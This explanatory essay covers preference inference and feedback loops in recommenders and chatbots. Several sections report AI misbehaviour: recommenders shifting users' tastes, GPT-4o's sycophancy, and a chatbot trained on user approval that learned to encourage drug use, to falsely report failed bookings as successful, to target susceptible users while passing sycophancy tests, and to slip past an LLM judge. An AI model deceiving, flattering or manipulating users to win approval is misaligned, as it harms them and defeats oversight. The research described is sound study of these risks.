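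Asking people questions can also provide information that their choices don't. The formula for screen time did not contain w, the direct effect of accumulated use on a person's life, so Allcott and colleagues asked people about it. Those who had received the payment reported that they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Changes in their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

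Ratings can also mislead, because people may infer what they like partly from what they have been doing. A listener who has played jazz all spring may give it a high score for that reason alone. If a service assigned the thirty hours of jazz at random, any difference in ratings would have to come from the listening. It would still be hard to know whether those listeners enjoyed jazz more or only thought of themselves as people who did.

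## When the system that infers preferences also supplies the feedback

An experimenter can separate learning from habit and taste by setting the feedback at random. But a recommender sets the feedback according to what it has already inferred, so the listener's next choices depend partly on that inference. The system then treats those choices as new evidence for the same inference.

### A page that follows the plays

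Suppose a music service records that a listener plays more jazz than folk and infers a preference for jazz. It gives jazz more of the home page. The listener sees more jazz, plays more of it, enjoys the albums, and becomes more likely to choose jazz again. The service counts the new plays and gives jazz even more of the page.

Suppose the listener follows the basic Erev–Roth rule and enjoys both genres equally. Every album is worth 1 point, and both propensities start at 1. The service is a static observer with β = 1, and its play counts start with one imaginary play of each genre. It infers a reward gap of ln(N_jazz/N_folk) from the counts and uses the softmax formula to divide the page between the genres, so each genre's share of the page equals its share of the counted plays. The listener picks a genre with probability proportional to its propensity times its share of the page.

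| Jazz albums so far, with no folk | Jazz share of the page | Chance of jazz next, without the service | Chance of jazz next, with the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 94% |

Each jazz album a listener chooses now raises their propensity to choose jazz and also leads the service to favour jazz on the page. After three jazz albums, the service's softmax model gives jazz a probability of 80 per cent, but listeners choose it 94 per cent of the time. Anyone who checked the forecasts would conclude that the service was right about these listeners' taste and had even underestimated how much they love jazz.

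Without the service, this listener's choices follow a Pólya urn model. The share of jazz can settle anywhere, but the listener keeps returning to both genres. With the service, 54 per cent of listeners only ever play the genre they happened to pick first, and the rest eventually play only one genre too. This is because, after n plays of one genre, the chance of playing the other is roughly proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n, and the sum of 1/n² over all n is finite.

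This can happen even when listeners really do enjoy one genre more than the other. If folk is worth 2 points and jazz 1, a listener who follows the basic rule without the service will eventually settle on folk, but with the service, about 40 per cent of listeners settle permanently on jazz.

An engineer could try to correct for the page's effect. After three jazz albums, the odds of jazz are 16 to 1, and the page accounts for a factor of 4. Dividing by that factor leaves 4 to 1, which is the ratio of the propensities, while the ratio of enjoyment is 1 to 1. The correction removes the effect of today's page, but not the effect of the plays that earlier pages encouraged.

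Occasional neutral pages, with half jazz and half folk, may not be enough either. Occasional exploration can get a robot and a learner unstuck when they have locked each other in, if the learner compares average payoffs. But an Erev–Roth listener also has to overcome the jazz they have already played. Suppose folk is worth twice as much as jazz and one page in ten is neutral. A listener stuck on jazz will never stop trying folk, but after t plays the number of folk plays grows only in proportion to about t^0.2, so folk's share of plays still shrinks towards zero. With these payoffs, neutral pages can get every listener unstuck only if they make up more than half of all pages.

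### Do recommenders change tastes?

Real recommenders are more complicated, but simulations of them produce similar loops. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a simulation in which users repeatedly chose from recommendations and the system then learned from their choices. Over the rounds, existing biases grew, the range of recommended items narrowed, and groups of users came to look more alike. The effect was stronger for women, who were a minority in the data and had given fewer ratings. The users' recorded profiles also shifted, but a profile only lists what someone has consumed, so this doesn't show that anyone's taste would change.

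Other models assume preference amplification, in which a person's taste moves towards whatever they consume and the recommender then serves the new taste. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) examines what this means for a service trying to reduce the amount of harmful content it shows. The obvious method is to subtract a penalty for harm from the score that the service maximises, but this may leave the best recommendations unchanged if the calculation treats tastes as fixed.

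Not all recommenders amplify sensitive content. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how often recommended items carry a content warning, such as one for gore, with how often the items in each user's history do. For films, recommending the most popular titles amplified such content most, while a standard method called SVD recommended less of it than users had already chosen. For fan fiction, random recommendations amplified it most. Random recommendations don't depend on users' behaviour, so amplification in this sense doesn't prove that there is a feedback loop.

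A researcher needs to know what users' tastes are to find out whether a recommender shifts them, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users. These users gradually adopted whatever preferences they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Some preferences made them more predictable, and so easier to engage. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. A third did the same but was penalised for recommending things that users would not have liked under their initial preferences, or under the ones they would have developed with random recommendations.

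| Recommender | Value by users' current preferences | By their initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences users had at each moment, but worse than nothing when judged by the preferences they started with. It had shifted users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

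Carroll and colleagues also propose using this to test a new recommender before its release. A service could train a model of its users on old records, then simulate how the recommender would change their preferences. In their tests, the learned model underestimated the damage done by the long-term recommender but still ranked it below the penalised one. The method relies on a correct rule connecting preferences to choices, though it still worked when the rule was moderately wrong.

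Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a recommender could do better by shifting preferences, and in 2022 they noted that nobody had measured how much real recommenders do this. Their baseline is also open to question. They treat the changes that would occur with random recommendations as "natural" and therefore fairly safe. But an Erev–Roth listener who enjoys both genres equally can end up anywhere between all jazz and all folk even with a neutral page, so staying close to that path would preserve the effects of chance in the first few weeks.

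### Engagement that users regret

A recommender can misread people even if their tastes never change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

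In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences are the ones that count. After each video, there is a probability p that the video appealed to the impulsive side, in which case the user watches the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It has a probability q of wanting more after each video, and once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. Let v be the average value of a wanted video and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The user then wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average and watches another p/(1 − p) before getting away, so a visit is worth

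(v − W)/(1 − q) − W p/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The platform tries two changes, one that makes its videos more worthwhile and one that makes them more tempting.

| Version | q | p | Videos per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 4.0 |
| More worthwhile | 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1.0 |

Both changes lengthen visits by three videos. A platform that measures only viewing would judge them equally successful, although one improves the visit and the other removes most of its value. If the platform keeps making its videos more tempting, visits will lengthen until p reaches about 0.83. At that point a visit has negative value, and the user's reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. The model therefore explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

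Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. They also think engagement can sometimes be a reliable guide, since a host can safely refill the salad bowl. A platform has to find out which kind of content it is serving, and they suggest using small amounts of other data to do so. If viewers can tell whether they are glad they stayed, asking a few hundred of them would distinguish the two versions in the table.

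### Training a chatbot on thumbs up

A chatbot that learns from its users' reactions is itself a reinforcement learner, since training makes it more likely to give responses that people liked. It also has more ways to affect those reactions than a recommender does, because it writes content instead of selecting it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this can lead. They put a safety-trained language model into conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model to favour the kinds of response that had earned approval, and repeated the cycle.

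Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. Users who wanted to take drugs approved of encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool themselves, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

In those tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2 per cent of users approved of harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. If approval is the measure of preference, the chatbot successfully inferred individual preferences. This targeting also makes the problem hard to find. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between the chatbot and the original model. Mixing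 safety examples into the training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice.

The weak point is that Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose their reactions. They did no experiments with real people, partly for ethical reasons. They argue that the result requires only a small minority of users to react this way. That is plausible for people seeking approval of a bad habit, but the simulations can't show how large the minority is or how clearly these users would reveal themselves.

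A milder case occurred in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report testing the effect of the thumbs data alone.

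Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are much the same kinds of reaction that the updated model had been trained to elicit, so their agreement with the training signal was weak evidence that the model was better for its users.

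### Wanting more and enjoying less

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A large experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, supports this explanation. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the model, and the participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

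At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness never differed. Over the same weeks, participants' sadness at the end of their conversations grew, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

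Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and in this experiment wanting increased while liking declined. A static observer who counted requests for companionship would infer that people enjoyed it more each week. An observer who relied on ratings from the first conversation would also overestimate its lasting appeal, and Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on such early reactions. Studies of phone use had already shown that consumption can create demand for more of the same, and this experiment shows that enjoyment can decline as that demand grows.

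The evidence that attachment grew is less clear than the evidence that enjoyment declined. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and some people feel sad at the end of any month-long routine. Participants also talked to the model on a fixed schedule, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have chosen to return. Moderately relationship-seeking versions of the model produced the most enjoyment and the most attachment, so making the model more relationship-seeking did not always strengthen these effects.

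### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they ask people directly which of two responses or behaviours they prefer and fit a reward function to the answers. The fit depends on a model of how people compare things, which may be wrong. The usual remedy is to improve the model, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's answers instead in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

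Their experiments used a driving game in which the player loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose one clip shows a car driving three moves away from the goal and collecting two coins, and another shows it driving three moves towards the goal and collecting none. The first clip scores −1 and the second −3, so someone who adds up the points in each clip will prefer the first. But the first car ends up six moves further from the goal than the second. Someone who also counts the points lost on those six moves will prefer the second clip by 4 points. Both people want the same thing, but an algorithm that assumes the wrong method of comparison will learn the wrong reward function.

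The researchers tried showing participants the relevant scores, training them to compare clips in a particular way, and rewording the question. Each method brought answers closer to at least one of the target models. Showing the scores works only if the researchers already know the reward function. Training had strong effects in the original game, but in a new game, training for one of the two models had no effect on answers. Participants may have found the method too tiring to apply there. Rewording is the easiest method to use, but it worked only for some models in some settings.

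Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the reward function. This is convincing in the game, because the rules fix what each outcome is worth and a clearer question helps people report it. With music or political advice, nobody can check whether the reward function has stayed the same. If a service teaches listeners to rate albums by how much each would help them develop a taste for jazz, they may start to want that taste.

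Whether this training is correction or influence therefore depends on whether the person's wants stay the same. A better fit between the person's answers and the model can't show whether they do, because the training taught the person to give answers that fit. A developer who uses such training can't then test the model by its fit, and would need other evidence, such as whether people later endorse what the system does based on their answers.

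### Which preferences should count?

Even a system that knew everything about a person's preferences at every moment would need a rule for which of them to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this choice. At step t, the person is in a cognitive state θ_t, which includes their tastes, beliefs and moods. Each state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's action changes the situation, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can also change θ. Any plan for the system therefore produces both a series of events and a series of cognitive states, each with its own reward function for evaluating those events.

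In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a believer, who values each further showing at 100. Suppose the system shows him three. Judged by his initial preferences, the total is −300. Judged by the preferences he has at each step, it is −100 + 100 + 100, or 100. Judged by his final preferences, it is 300. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that serves his initial preferences will leave him alone, while one that serves either his preferences at each step or his final preferences will convert him.

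Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement come close to the second rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases where one irreversible step changes the person's reward function. They prove that a system following this rule will always make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person can get a higher average reward than the original one.

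This complicates the promise to weight long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon removes some bad incentives. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. But a longer horizon also gives the system time for slower kinds of influence and more time to benefit from them. For example, if a chatbot makes a user dependent on flattery, that user may be satisfied for years.

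Serving initial preferences has two faults, though it seems safer. If the system first interacts with Bob after his conversion, it will keep him a believer and convert him again if he ever changes his mind. It can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if an assistant persuades him to become one. A system that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes.

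Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all.

| Preferences the system serves | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Those the person has at the start | People cannot change their minds, and may end up in lives they dislike |
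| Those they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help them develop further, and may still influence them |
| Those at each step, provided the system doesn't alter their development | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Those at the present step, ignoring the future | Quick influence such as clickbait remains, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged set, such as fully informed preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may still change the person |
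| All those the person could come to have | Doing nothing is often the only option |

Informed preferences are attractive because they seem to separate teaching from manipulation. The listener who has never heard good folk would presumably want the service to consider what they would choose if they had. But hearing enough folk to be informed might also change their taste, and different albums might change it in different ways. The same listener may therefore have several possible informed preferences, and the service would have to choose among them.

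The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a plan only if the person would find it at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. Among those plans, it rules out any plan if another would be better under one set of preferences and no worse under the others. The rule never trades a loss under one set of preferences for a gain under another, so it doesn't need a common scale for comparing them. But a plan is blocked if it is worse than inaction under even one set. Suppose a year of free jazz would be worth −5 to a listener under their January preferences and 50 under the preferences they would have by December. The rule would forbid the service from introducing them to the music, even though they would come to love it.

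The numbers alone don't show whether a change is good or bad. If the example involved music lessons that Bob dreads now but would later love, instead of conspiracy theories, the formal problem would be the same, but many people would want the system to go ahead. The two cases differ in how the change comes about and whether Bob would accept being changed in that way. The formal model cannot directly express a preference about one's own preferences, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

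The model also measures influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, but a home page has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean there. The examples prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often do an acceptable job of helping friends and children whose preferences are changing, without a theory of whose preferences count.

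### Buttons, instructions and standards

Letting people object outside their ordinary choices can weaken the loop. With a "don't show me this" button, the reflective side of Kleinberg and colleagues' user can have the crisps removed. In the home page example, suppose a listener who has played three jazz albums asks the service to stop favouring jazz, and it returns to a neutral page. The chance that the next album is jazz falls from 94 to 80 per cent. The remaining bias comes from the listener's own propensities, which the button doesn't affect.

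But a listener who enjoys jazz and has never tried folk has no reason to press the button, and Bob, once converted, would ask for more. If the system also learns from button presses, it has an incentive to prevent them. The chatbot, for example, had learned to avoid complaints by hiding its booking errors.

Stated instructions can express much more. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company regards faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another value is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed this would have a reason not to make its user dependent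 on it, even if the user gave that a thumbs up.

Instructions don't remove the need to infer, however. OpenAI wants models to understand intentions and values in situations the instructions don't address, and the new Spec explains how past conversations and memories should inform that understanding. If the model helped shape those conversations, they partly reflect its own influence. The evidence on whether memory makes this worse is mixed. OpenAI found in 2025 that memory sometimes increased sycophancy, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, giving the model access to earlier chats didn't change how much people liked it.

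People also give instructions that conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Both instructions are clear, but the assistant has to decide which one to follow. Examples in a document like OpenAI's Model Spec could help, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in hard cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI also admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

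Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a larger change. They argue that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A therapist who encourages a patient's drug use has failed as a therapist, even if the patient is grateful. Such a standard doesn't depend on one user's preferences, so a system can't meet it by changing them. But the people who set the standard may disagree, and they may impose their own tastes on everyone else. The standard also gives little help with ordinary choices, such as whether a music service should play a particular listener jazz or folk tonight.

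A system also has to detect when it is breaking a standard. Williams and colleagues tried a crude version of this remedy, using another language model as a judge to find and remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no form of it worked reliably. In the therapy conversations, the judge could identify harmful advice, but the chatbot learned to give it from borderline conversations the judge had left in. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of making the trip, and the judge often failed to remove those conversations.
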